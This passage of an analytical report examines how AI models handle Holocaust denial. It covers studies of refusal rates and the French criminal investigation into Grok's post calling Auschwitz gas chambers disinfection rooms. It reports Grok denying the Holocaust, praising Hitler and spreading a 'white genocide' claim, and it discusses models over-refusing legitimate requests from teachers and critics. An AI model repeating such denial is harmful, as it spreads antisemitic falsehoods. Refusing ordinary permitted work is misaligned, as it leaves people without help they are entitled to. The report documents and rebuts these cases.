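ADL's prompt adds to the doubt because it asked for "the most likely answer" to each question, which a model could take as a request to predict what most people would say. The test was meant to measure only the model's own assertions, so it does not show whether a model that rejects denial would write a denial essay for a user.

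In a later study, the ADL did ask open-source models, which users can run themselves, for such a text. The Forward reports that 14% of the models produced material supporting Holocaust denial, which German records and the killers' testimony refute. The 14% may be a share of responses rather than models, since other figures in the article count responses. Either way, most of the attempts failed even though the user controlled the software.

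For ADL's largest test, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), researchers held more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, using survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, requests to summarise documents, and images. The models refuted Holocaust denial and other traditional anti-Jewish claims better than anti-Zionist or extremist ones. They did best on survey questions and worst on document summaries, where some argued for hateful theories without any warning or rebuttal. A model may therefore answer correctly when asked directly about the Holocaust but still produce propaganda when asked to summarise a pamphlet that denies it. This is unconfirmed, because ADL's press release does not give separate results for denial in each format.

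In one task, according to JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*, researchers gave the models an article promoting Holocaust denial, which the documentary record disproves, and asked for a summary and supporting talking points. A model scored higher if it refused and explained why. Rewarding refusal makes sense for the talking points, but a museum curator or content moderator may need a summary of a denial article. A single score for the combined task cannot show whether a model would summarize the article for them.

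Sources can also be a problem when a model answers in its own voice. An ADL researcher told Jewish Louisville that one model, when answering a prompt about the Holocaust, had cited an article in *The Unz Review* that referred to "Jewish financiers". The article dates from January 2026, after ADL had finished testing for the Index. Such a citation could lead a student from an accurate answer to antisemitic propaganda.

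### The same refusal, scored in opposite ways

Six developers appear in both the free-speech study and the ADL Index. Their order in one is almost exactly the reverse of their order in the other:

| Developer | Prompts accepted, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues | Index score out of 100, ADL |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 100% | 21 |
| Meta | 95% | 31 |
| Google | 91% | 49 |
| DeepSeek | 80% | 50 |
| OpenAI | 80% | 57 |
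| Anthropic | 73% | 80 |

Two unrelated rankings would match this closely only about once in 360 times. But the comparison covers only six developers, the prompts differed, the model versions may have differed too, and ADL also gave credit for good rebuttals, so the match doesn't prove much. Still, both tests may partly measure how readily a model does what the user asks. Neither ranking shows why Claude refuses more often than Grok, or whether either model applies human rights law, a hate-speech rule or some other standard.

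### The Oversight Board's test of political criticism

Meta's Oversight Board has come closer to testing a particular standard, though on a different subject. Its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) compared countries that enforce laws against criticising the authorities with countries that have none or rarely enforce them. The restrictive group was Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The permissive group was Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

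In March 2026, researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI with seven prompts. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three asked for a yes-or-no opinion on whether a leader or institution had done a good job, deserved support or deserved protest. The last two asked the model to justify violence against the authorities or to joke about it. The researchers used four targets in each country, repeated every request five times and collected 13,524 usable responses.

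All the prompts were in English and came from an internet address in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws applied. The researchers switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters and told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly. A flyer that praised its target or was neutral counted as a refusal. Automated classifiers labelled the responses, and their labels matched those of human reviewers in 97% of a test sample.

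The models refused 14% of requests for critical material about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, countries and targets, the Oversight Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.8 to 27, because the comparison covers only ten countries.

The difference did not extend to the other requests. The models refused to give opinions 41% of the time for both groups, and refused the violent requests 94% of the time for permissive countries and 92% for restrictive ones. When they gave opinions, they were more likely to tell users to support permissive governments and less likely to say there were good reasons to protest against restrictive ones. Of the 232 responses advising against protest in restrictive countries, 57% mentioned risk in their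 reasoning, compared with 12% of the 145 such responses for permissive countries.

Refusal rates also varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the Board calls "Claude Sonnet 4", refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive countries and 59% of those about restrictive ones. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none about permissive countries and 30% about restrictive ones, while Grok 4 Fast refused none for either group. The figures for some other models are unreliable because the Board's text is inconsistent with its table on Taiwan. According to the text, Gemini 3 Flash refused no requests for critical material, but according to the table, it refused a quarter of those about Taiwan.

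Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the most direct sign that laws influence a model's answers. It refused to write a flyer criticising the King of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarch. The user was in Australia, where criticising the king is legal. However, the Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation for a refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

Two results suggest that the models don't simply copy national laws. Taiwan protects political criticism, but it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Turkey punishes insults to its president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote all five flyers criticising President Erdoğan. The models' responses may reflect how sensitive a subject appears in their training data, or an attempt to protect users from arrest. The Board could not determine the cause but thought that training data, later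 fine-tuning and company policy might all contribute.

The Board asked developers to publish how they respond to government demands that affect their models, and to tell users when a legal restriction has shaped an answer and which country imposed it. For Holocaust denial, such a notice would let a user in the United States know whether French or German law had influenced a refusal.

### What the Board's study shows about denial laws

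The Board did not ask about the Holocaust, and its ten countries did not include France or Germany. Its results show that models can treat requests about a country in ways that resemble that country's restrictions, even when the user is elsewhere. A model could plausibly apply European Holocaust denial laws to Americans in the same way, but the results are not direct evidence that any model does.

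The Board also had an easier question to answer, because criticism of the Thai king is not in itself false or hateful. An accuracy or hate-speech rule therefore gives a model little reason to refuse a flyer criticising him. Holocaust denial is false, usually hateful and illegal in many countries. If a model refuses to write that Jews invented the gas chambers, a lie that Höss's testimony refutes, any of these reasons could explain the refusal.

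*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway et al., 2026) tested models on scenarios involving trade-offs between rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and other interests. The models accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political rights, which include freedom of expression. Their answers also depended on the language of the prompt, instructions meant to steer them, and whether they rated a statement or answered freely.

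That last finding is another reason not to rely on ADL's 2025 agreement scale alone. The study also doesn't show whether models act in line with their judgments. A model might say that the state should not punish a Holocaust denier and still refuse to write an essay for him.

The EuroSafeAI Alignment Index, in EuroSafeAI's *Research Output*, draws partly on the case law of the European Court of Human Rights. But its overall score averages four measures, so a high score does not show that a model's answers follow the Court's presumption that Holocaust denial incites hatred.

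### What would separate the standards

A refusal rate doesn't show which standard a model applies. A model that refuses 90% of requests for essays denying the Holocaust might be applying a rule against falsehoods, a rule against hatred of Jews, or French law. A low rate could mean that the developer allows such essays on principle or that it trained the model badly. To tell the standards apart, researchers would have to change one feature of the request at a time and see whether the answer changes.

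The table uses the claim that Treblinka was only a transit camp, which the transport records and the excavated gas chambers disprove.

| Standard | Change that should affect the answer | Change that should not |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The user asks what Treblinka was instead of requesting an essay | The user moves from the United States to France |
| Hate speech | The essay adds that Jews invented the gas chambers, a lie that their remains refute | The user moves from the United States to France |
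| National law | A user in France wants a public post instead of private notes | A French user's public post becomes openly hostile, since bare denial is already a crime there |
| Human rights | The user will address a large, hostile crowd instead of a seminar | The user's country passes a law against denial alone |

These predictions are simplified. An accuracy rule might also prevent a model from writing a deceptive essay, and a hate-speech rule might treat every denial as hateful. A human rights standard also affects how a model responds, because it favours the mildest effective measure. A model following it might write the essay with a correction where another would refuse.

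National law is the easiest standard to isolate because researchers can use a second false claim as a control. Denying the Armenian genocide is also false, since historians have documented both the killings and the intent behind them, but neither France nor the United States has a specific criminal offence of denying it. Researchers could ask for matching essays on both genocides, telling the model in half the chats that the user is in Paris and in the other half that he is in Chicago. If *r* is the refusal rate, they would calculate:

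*D* = [*r*(Holocaust, Paris) − *r*(Holocaust, Chicago)] − [*r*(Armenia, Paris) − *r*(Armenia, Chicago)]

If the model refuses the Holocaust essay 80% of the time in Paris and 60% in Chicago, and the Armenian essay 45% and 40% of the time, *D* is 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. The subtraction removes any general increase in refusals for users in France, as well as any higher refusal rate for Holocaust denial that applies in every country. The remaining difference would be evidence that the model responds to French denial law. Researchers would need about 310 independent responses in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

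The test fails if the model refuses every Holocaust essay, because French law then cannot raise the refusal rate. The refusal rate for the Board's violent requests was close to this limit. Researchers could avoid the limit by asking for a dry essay about railway timetables, or by replacing the Holocaust with the genocide in Rwanda. Denying that genocide is also a crime in France, and the convictions of its organisers show that the denial is also false. A result of zero would not completely rule out legal influence, because a model might have learned only that France punishes "genocide denial" and so refuse the Armenian essay in Paris too.

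The same researchers should test the model's own assertions and its help for teachers separately from its willingness to write essays. They should also vary the wording, because repeating one prompt 310 times would reveal more about that prompt than about denial. Reviewers who do not know the user's stated location could then sort each response into one of five groups:

- a refusal without an explanation
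- a refusal that explains the evidence
- the requested text with a correction
- a text arguing the opposite
- the requested text without a correction

With this record, free-speech advocates and the ADL could each score the same answers by their own standards. The researchers could share the denial essays privately with anyone checking the results, rather than publish them where others could copy them.

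Even a clear result would show only which standard best predicts the model's answers, not whether the developer chose that standard. A model's answers could match French law even if the company's instructions never mention it, because the people who rated answers during training might have learned what speech is acceptable in a country that bans Holocaust denial. To trace the cause, outsiders would need the rating guidelines and the system instructions. If a developer releases versions of the model from before and after fine-tuning, researchers can compare them to see whether the refusals appeared during fine-tuning.

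## Grok's denial posts and the French criminal case, 2025–2026

Since May 2026, investigating judges in Paris have been examining whether anyone committed a crime when Grok, the xAI model built into the social network X, posted that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection. The testimony of Rudolf Höss, the camp's commandant, and the ruins at Birkenau show that this claim is false. The judges can demand evidence that outside researchers rarely see, such as a developer's internal records.

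### Three incidents in 2025

In mid-May 2025, a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis had murdered. Grok gave the figure of six million but wrote that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence", on the grounds that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. Primary evidence is abundant, including the Einsatzgruppen's own reports.

xAI said that somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system instructions on 14 May, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok had been inserting the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. xAI's statement did not mention the Holocaust. It was Grok, in later replies, that blamed the same change for its answer on the death toll. The explanation is plausible, but a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence. xAI promised to review changes to the instructions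 more strictly.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. X took the Hitler comments down after complaints (Corbet, 2026, *Paris prosecutors raid X offices as part of investigation*). xAI apologised and blamed an update, live for 16 hours, that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. The update included instructions to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Most of Grok's posts in this episode did not deny the Holocaust. French law has a separate offence of glorifying crimes against humanity, which would fit praise of Hitler better.

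The French case concerns a third incident, a reply that Grok posted in French on 17 November 2025 in a thread started by a convicted Holocaust denier. Justice Info's *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* quotes the reply, which described the Auschwitz gas chambers as "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions. The SS used Zyklon B to murder people in the gas chambers. It also used the poison to delouse clothing in other rooms at Auschwitz, a fact that deniers exploit. Grok also attributed the accepted account to a cultural taboo and to laws that it said suppress reassessment. The account in fact rests on the testimony of perpetrators and survivors and on the physical remains.

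By 18:00 GMT on the Wednesday, the post was still online and had a million views, more than 2,000 times as many views as the Squidward meme that Meta's Oversight Board considered. WTOP reports that Grok later posted that the reply was wrong and had been deleted, and cited evidence that the Nazis had killed more than a million people in the gas chambers. The retraction was right about the gas chambers but imprecise about the number, because historians' estimate of about 1.1 million deaths at Auschwitz includes people who were shot or died of hunger and disease.

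### From an algorithm complaint to a denial case

The Paris investigation began ten months before the Auschwitz post, with complaints unrelated to the Holocaust. According to the city's public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025), a member of parliament and a senior official at a public institution each reported X on 12 January 2025 because they suspected somebody was using its algorithm for foreign interference. The member of parliament, Éric Bothorel of President Macron's party, also complained of Musk's personal interventions in running the platform, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's Investigation into Elon Musk's X*. On 9 July the prosecutors assigned the case to the gendarmerie, one of France's two national police forces.

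Prosecutors added the Auschwitz post to their case on 19 November 2025 and said they would analyse how the AI worked. Government ministers and the French Human Rights League (LDH) had also reported the post. LDH's *Perquisition dans les locaux de X* (2026) confirms that the League's complaint was for contesting a crime against humanity. The anti-racism group SOS Racisme announced a similar complaint. Prosecutors widened the case again in January 2026, after Grok had produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent.

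On 3 February 2026, French investigators searched X's Paris offices with support from Europol, the EU's police agency. Parquet de Paris (2026) announced the same day that it had summoned Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April as the platform's managers "in fact and in law" at the time of the events. A person questioned this way is not under arrest, may leave at any time and may stay silent, although the authorities record any answers (Reuters, *Why French prosecutors are investigating Elon Musk's X*, 2026).

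Neither of them came. Prosecutors "noted the absence of those summoned" and said the investigation would go on without them (Turki, 2026, *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X*).

### Who has been charged

On 6 May 2026 the prosecutors opened a judicial investigation, which put investigating judges in charge. The Parquet de Paris (2026) lists nine offences, most of which concern images of children, sexual deepfakes, personal data, private correspondence or the manipulation of computer systems. The ninth is "contesting a crime against humanity, facilitated by the artificial intelligence Grok".

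The office asked the judges to place five parties under formal investigation: Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, xAI and X.AI Holdings Corp, which owned the other two companies at the time of the Auschwitz post. Formal investigation (*mise en examen*) is the nearest French equivalent to being charged. It requires serious or consistent evidence, and the judges decide later whether to send the case to trial or drop it. According to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), if the people summoned fail to appear, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing them under formal investigation.

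Some press coverage blurred the difference between requesting charges and bringing them. SAN's *France escalates case against Elon Musk over X content and AI posts* (2026) reported in May that Musk "faces preliminary criminal charges", but the prosecutor's statement shows only that her office had requested them. The statement also does not specify which of the nine offences it attributes to which of the five. In early September, an AFP profile of Johanna Brousse, who heads the office's cybercrime section, still said she had requested a formal investigation of Musk and mentioned no decision by the judges (Boursorama's *Face à l'explosion de la criminalité en ligne, une "cybercombattante" au tribunal* (2026)).

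In August, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed unconfirmed reports that magistrates were considering treating X as a co-author of its users' offences. This could in theory lead to heavier penalties or even to blocking the site.

### Who published the Auschwitz post

Prosecutors should have little difficulty showing that the content of the post is Holocaust denial. In September 2026 a Paris court sentenced Vincent Reynouard, the denier who had challenged the Gayssot Act in 2016, to eight months in prison for magazine articles calling the gas chambers "Soviet propaganda". Höss's testimony refutes that claim. The court held that denying the gas chambers amounts to denying the Holocaust "through the questioning of one of its principal methods", according to The Times of Israel's *French Holocaust denier handed eight-month jail sentence*. The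 same reasoning covers a claim that the chambers were for disinfection.

But Reynouard wrote his articles and chose to publish them, whereas no person wrote Grok's reply, and a model cannot stand trial. The prosecutors' phrase "facilitated by" suggests that they regard Grok as the means by which some person or company contested the crime. Article 24 bis does not contain that phrase, so the judges will have to decide whose act the reply was.

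Under French law, prosecutors pursuing a statement published online turn first to the director of publication, if the message was fixed before the public saw it, then to the author, and then to the producer. The rule assumes that a director can read a text before it appears. Grok's reply existed for perhaps a few seconds before it went online, so it was literally "fixed", but no editor could have checked it. A court could still hold that a company that chose to publish without an editor cannot use that choice as a defence. I would not assume that it would do so in a criminal case, where judges must read the law strictly.

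| Possible defendant | Link to the November post | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A user in the thread | Prompted the reply | Grok's account published it, and the user may not have asked for a denial |
| Elon Musk | Manager of X in fact, according to the prosecutors | They must show that he was legally its publisher, or that he knowingly took part |
| Linda Yaccarino | Manager of X in law until July 2025 | She left four months before the post |
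| X Corp, xAI, X.AI Holdings | Ran the platform, built the model or owned both | French press law normally exempts companies from criminal liability for offences under this order of responsibility |

Prosecutors can pursue a company for most French crimes, including several on the May list, but parliament has kept only individuals liable for press offences such as Holocaust denial. The request to investigate all five parties therefore does not mean that all five could be convicted of denial.

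Complicity may not be an easier route, because it would require a principal offence by somebody else. Anyone who knowingly helped a user to post a denial essay could be an accomplice, but in the November incident the denial came from Grok's own account. WTOP describes the allegation as complicity in denying crimes against humanity, but the May statement uses the word "complicity" only for the images of children.

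xAI has argued in another context that users are to blame for what they get Grok to produce. In July 2026 it sued a user whom it accused of bypassing the safeguards to make sexual images of children, a lawsuit described in *xAI d'Elon Musk, ne pouvant plus nier que Grok génère du contenu*. The argument has some force where somebody worked to defeat the safeguards. It has less where the model volunteers a falsehood in a public thread. Two American states have rejected it even for images. Libnanews' *Grok* (2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, and other companies behind Grok that November. They blame the companies for building image generation into a social network without the safeguards they had promised. No court has ruled on those claims.

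### Knowledge and intent

French law requires intent for a crime of this kind unless the statute says otherwise, and Article 24 bis contains no such exception. The courts require only that the defendant knew he was publishing a denialist statement. That is easier to prove against a magazine editor, who has read the article, than in Grok's case, because probably no human knew what Grok's reply contained when it appeared.

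One way prosecutors could get around this problem is to argue that xAI knew the risk after the incidents of May and July and failed to act. Reuters reports that experts it consulted believe safeguards could have prevented hateful output. This would be good evidence of negligence, but it may not prove the offence of denial, because French criminal law does not generally treat running a known risk as intending the result.

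Their second argument concerns the days after publication, when the reply stayed up from Monday until at least Wednesday evening while complaints mounted. If a manager with power over the account learned of the reply and left it there, he knew what the service was publishing. Internal messages that investigators may have seized in February could matter more on this point than any analysis of the model. Even if they proved his knowledge, a court would still have to accept that leaving up a machine's statement counts as contesting a crime.

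The answer could also depend on what caused the post. If an engineer added a line telling Grok to question the gas chambers, a person intended the resulting denial, and the engineer looks much like its author. If the model instead picked up the disinfection claim from denial websites in its training data, or imitated the denier in whose thread it was replying, nobody intended Grok's denial. If Grok's account of the May incident is true, that incident was closer to the first case, though an instruction to distrust mainstream narratives is still less than an instruction to deny the Holocaust. The available sources do not establish which kind of case the November post was.

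### Hosting immunity

A social network is not normally liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about the post. Clubic's *Traité d'arnaqueur sur Facebook, un invité de Cyril Hanouna voulait l'identité* (2026) summarises the French rule, which requires hosts to remove manifestly illegal content promptly once they know about it. Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, gives hosts a similar defence across the EU.

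That defence covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user. A user's prompt to Grok fits this description, but Grok's answer does not fit it well because the company's own model composed it. If this reading is right, the magistrates do not need the bold theory reported in August. They can hold that Grok's posts are not users' posts without challenging X's status as a host of users' posts.

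X could reply that xAI was a user like any other, with an account called Grok, because X Corp and xAI were separate companies under one parent when the Auschwitz post appeared. But Article 6 also withdraws the immunity when the user acts under the host's "authority or control". Whether one sister company controls another is debatable, but X gave Grok a place in its interface that no ordinary user gets, and a court would probably look at that rather than at the corporate structure.

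A ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on 16 July 2026 weakens X's position. Italy had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted gambling. According to Legal 500's *Plateformes En Ligne* (2026), the Court denied Google the hosts' immunity because Google reviewed channels and their videos before entering into commercial partnerships. That review gave Google an active role even though it was automated. If a platform can lose immunity by automatically reviewing other people's videos, it is difficult to see how it could keep immunity when its own system writes the text. However, the case did not involve AI-generated content, and even without immunity, prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the offence.

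### What the Digital Services Act adds

Under the DSA, national and EU law determine whether Holocaust denial is illegal, so Grok's reply can count as illegal content in France but not in a member state whose law requires incitement. The Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

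These duties suit machine-written denial better than Article 24 bis does, because the Commission need not identify an author or prove criminal intent. It can ask whether X assessed the risk of Grok producing denial before giving it a public account, and what X changed after May and July 2025. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports listed Grok as a possible risk. She argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. X could respond that the Act was written for platforms, not AI models, but that argument is weak because Grok posts on the platform.

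The Commission opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026 because of the sexualised images, and it was still open in early December. X's only DSA fine so far, €120 million in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor register of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data (Entrevue's *Amende de 120 millions contre X*). None of these grounds concerns Holocaust denial, but the fine is more than 2,600 times the maximum for an ordinary offence under the Gayssot Act, which suggests that a large company has more reason to fear DSA proceedings than prosecution under that Act.

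The Act also protects speech to some extent, because platforms must consider freedom of expression among other rights. If X stopped Grok from discussing Auschwitz at all, it would reduce the risk of denial, but students could not use Grok to learn why the disinfection story is false.

### The objections of X and the US government

X called the investigation "politically motivated" in July 2025 and accused the prosecutors of distorting French law to restrict free speech. It objected that they wanted its recommendation algorithm and real-time data on all users' posts. After the search, X called the allegations baseless and said the raid was staged, and Musk spoke of a "political attack".

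The US Justice Department has refused to help with the French investigation. Euronews' *Will Elon Musk appear before the French courts* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, says the department considers the investigation an attempt to interfere with an American company that the First Amendment protects. In September 2026 the US government also asked to join X's court challenge to the DSA fine. It argues that the Commission tried to extend its authority to American companies outside its jurisdiction and to Musk himself. The EU's General Court had not yet decided whether to let the US government join the case.

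The French response is based on territorial jurisdiction. Prosecutor Laure Beccuau says the aim is to make platforms comply with the law that applies in France and to protect victims. Brousse told AFP that the authorities must make sure "these billionaires" obey the law, however influential they are. Bothorel asked X whether it thought itself above French, European and even American law.

France is right on jurisdiction, because the First Amendment limits American authorities, not French ones. French law probably covers a French-language reply with a million views if people in France were among its readers. The accusation of political motives is harder to dismiss for the original complaint, which came from a politician in the president's party and concerned how Musk ran a platform. It is less convincing for the denial allegation, because prosecutors had a public post and a 35-year-old law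 that they have also used against obscure pamphleteers.

The free-speech objection is stronger than Bothorel allowed in his reply. French law punishes denial without requiring proof of incitement, and the UN Human Rights Committee objected to such laws in paragraph 49 of General Comment 34. X could make that argument without citing the First Amendment. The American refusal also has a practical effect, because the people and records that could explain the November post are largely in the United States.

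### Paragraph 49 when nobody held the opinion

If a French court convicts Musk over the Auschwitz post, paragraph 49's objection to penalising "opinions about historical facts" would not, read literally, cover the case. Grok has no rights under the Covenant, and nobody suggests that Musk was expressing his own view about Zyklon B, which the SS used to murder people in the gas chambers.

Article 19(2) protects people who impart information, whether or not they agree with it. Patrice Boizeau, the editor convicted with Faurisson, could have invoked it even if he had rejected Faurisson's claims. Convicting Musk as publisher would therefore restrict expression, and France would have to justify it under the three-part test. Only individuals can complain to the Committee, so Musk could bring a case but xAI could not. The companies could go to the European Court of Human Rights instead.

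The flaw that paragraph 49 identifies is also in the law, whoever the defendant is. If a general ban on false accounts of history breaches the Covenant, it still does so when a machine produced the account. France would reply that the Committee judges particular convictions, as it did in *Faurisson*, and that this one protected Jews from a lie that reached a very large audience. On those facts, France could point to a more specific threat than the Committee had before it in 1996, when it accepted the minister's general remark about denial and antisemitism.

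I think the outcome would depend on whether the measure was necessary. Requiring xAI to correct the post, notify the people who saw it and retest the model would not silence any person's opinion, and the objection in paragraph 49 barely applies to such measures. But it would be hard to call imprisoning a manager who did not know of the post the least intrusive way of protecting anyone when correction and a regulator's fine were available. Imprisonment would also give every developer a reason to make its model avoid the subject, which would harm people who ask about Auschwitz in good faith.

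If the judges find that somebody told Grok to cast doubt on the gas chambers, or knowingly left the denial online to promote it, the case would become an ordinary one against a human speaker who acted with intent. The dispute over whether *Faurisson* is still good law would then matter again.

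## Which standard an AI model should follow: the arguments as they stand in 2026

Scholars, UN experts, Jewish organisations and free-speech groups disagree about what an AI model should do when a student, a playwright or a denier asks it about the Holocaust, but mostly over a small part of what people ask. The Paris judges will not settle that question, though they may decide who is responsible for one post about Auschwitz.

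### Six requests and five standards

Six requests cover most of the difficult ground:

- A student asks whether the Holocaust happened.
- A teacher asks what deniers claim and why it is false.
- A user asks for a persuasive post arguing that Treblinka was only a transit camp, which the transport records and the rubble of the gas chambers disprove.
- A playwright asks for a denier's lines in a scene.
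- An archivist asks for a translation of a denier's pamphlet.
- A social network asks for a moderation label for a meme claiming that Europe had too few Jews for six million to have died, a claim that pre-war and post-war population data refute.

The first of the five standards is UN guidance, which here means General Comment 34, the Rabat factors and the UN Guiding Principles, applied to companies as David Kaye proposed. The other four are French or German law, the hate-speech rule that the majority of Meta's Oversight Board upheld, factual accuracy, and the developer's own discretion. The Board was ruling on users' posts, so applying its reasoning to a model's own text goes further than the Board did. The table is this report's own analysis.

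| Request | UN guidance | French or German law | Board majority's rule | Factual accuracy | Developer's discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the Holocaust happen? | Answer truthfully | Answer truthfully | Answer truthfully | Answer yes, with the evidence | Answer or avoid the subject |
| What do deniers claim, and why is it false? | Help | Help | Help | Help, with the rebuttal | Help or refuse |
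| Persuasive denial post | Refuse if it would incite; otherwise justify any refusal | Refuse if the user means to publish it there | Refuse | No clear result | Write or refuse |
| Denier's lines in a play | Write | Write, unless the play is a pretext | Write if the scene exposes the denier | Write | Write or refuse |
| Translation for an archive | Translate | Translate | Translate | Translate faithfully, lies included | Translate or refuse |
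| Label for a denial meme | Denial; weigh the context before removing it | Illegal; hide it in France and Germany | Violation; remove it everywhere | False; add a correction | Whatever the developer chooses |

The standards other than discretion largely agree on four of the six requests. A truthful answer to the student restricts nobody's speech, breaks no law and attacks no one. The teacher's request is just as easy, because the right to seek information covers it and Meta's rule allows posts that condemn denial or raise awareness of it. Section 130 of the German criminal code also has an exception for education, research, art and reporting.

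The play is a slightly harder case. French judges look for bad faith, and a playwright does not show it merely by putting a Holocaust denier on stage. But artistic performance is not always protected. The Strasbourg court refused to protect a comedy show in which Dieudonné had honoured Faurisson. Meta's exceptions cover condemnation, raising awareness and satire. A serious play in which nobody answers the denier doesn't fit any of them neatly, so a model that applied the Board's rule mechanically might refuse a scene that French law permits.

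The archivist needs a translation that is faithful to the source, because correcting the pamphlet's lies would leave the archive with a false record of what the denier wrote. The model cannot check that the user is an archivist, but a denier can get the same translation from ordinary translation software. A general refusal would therefore hinder archivists more than deniers.

The standards lead to different results for the persuasive post and the meme. Under the Board majority's rule, a sincere denial is an attack on Jews however politely the user words it. Under French law, the result depends most on whether the user publishes it. Under UN guidance, a developer would have to consider the likely audience and effect, and explain why a milder response would not be enough. An accuracy standard can establish that the post is false, but not whether a model may write falsehoods on request.

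The disagreement is easier to manage with the meme, because a model can label the post without deciding what happens to it. The model could report separately that the meme contains Holocaust denial, that it is probably illegal in France and Germany, and that it does not call for action against Jews. The network could then apply its own policy. A single label such as "hate speech" hides these differences, and using one led the Board to complain that Meta could not measure its enforcement against denial.

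Wrongly deleting a rebuttal of Holocaust denial harms both the person who wrote it and the people who would have learned from it. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), by ECNL, a European organisation that works on civil-society law, discusses moderation by language models under the separate rights to expression, information and opinion. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) warns that harm is particularly likely when automated moderation has no human oversight and misses context such as parody. A network should therefore have a person review posts that may be satire.

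Discretion permits either result almost everywhere in the table. It describes an American developer's legal position in the United States fairly well, but users can't predict an answer from it, and it gives the developer no reason to prefer one answer over the other.

### Whether a refusal restricts anyone

A user whose request is refused is not fined or imprisoned. He can still write the Treblinka post himself, even though the excavations show it is false. On this argument, a developer is like a ghostwriter, who may turn down a commission without censoring the client.

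Human rights law gives the comparison some support. De Baets quotes the Human Rights Committee's view that freedom of expression includes the freedom not to express an opinion, so a state could not force a human ghostwriter to produce denial. But the Covenant gives that freedom to people, not to companies or AI models. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and who (or what) is responsible* (2025), the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre gives a "hard 'no'" to the idea that AI has human rights. Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, took the same view after Grok insulted Polish politicians. Users' own right to free expression does not depend on the model having rights, but no treaty entitles them to make a particular company write for them.

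A developer that claims authorship of its model's output should also accept responsibility for it. After Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a grieving passenger about a discount, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Index on Censorship recounts that the airline lost in 2024 and had to compensate the passenger. A company would be in a similarly weak position if it refused to let its model write denial posts because the words would be the company's own, then blamed the user when the model wrote one.

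Some experts think the user contributes more than the ghostwriter comparison suggests. Jonathan Hall, who reviews terrorism legislation for the British government, told Index that a model's text depends so heavily on the prompt that it is hard to see how an engineer could be liable for it. He also said that anyone who draws a sharp distinction between human and AI expression "is not living in the real world".

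The Council of Europe text offers a way to decide such cases individually. It notes that people still debate whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression, and that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI. It proposes four considerations:

- whether a person directed the text or an automated process produced it
- how and why the developer designed the system as it did
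- what substance the person contributed
- how closely the output follows the person's intention

These considerations apply differently to requests that a simple rule would treat alike. A man who pastes in his own essay on Treblinka and asks the model to correct the grammar can make a good claim that the result is his expression, even though the transport records disprove what it says. If he types only "write something shocking about Treblinka", his claim is weak. Nobody can claim a denial that the model produces unprompted as their own expression. On this report's reading, refusing to correct the grammar therefore needs more justification than refusing to write the essay, even though either refusal would leave the same falsehood unpublished.

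Critics of refusals answer the ghostwriter comparison by arguing that refusals limit people's access to information. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt of The Future of Free Speech told Index on Censorship that more people will use chatbots to get information, so heavy restrictions reduce the range of perspectives they can find. A client can try another ghostwriter, but a few companies supply the models behind many products. The Oversight Board points out that one model may power a company's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and an independent developer's writing app. If the model refuses a whole subject, the businesses that build on it may struggle to override the restriction.

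This is a good argument for protecting the teacher but a much weaker one for protecting the user who wants the Treblinka post. He is not looking for information, and his readers, who are, would get a falsehood that the excavated gas chambers disprove. Because a few models reach so many people, they would also do more harm if they wrote denial freely. The Council of Europe warns of censorship by badly designed filters, but also warns that neglected moderation can help hate speech spread. A developer with that much reach should explain its refusals, but its reach does not oblige it to write whatever a user wants.

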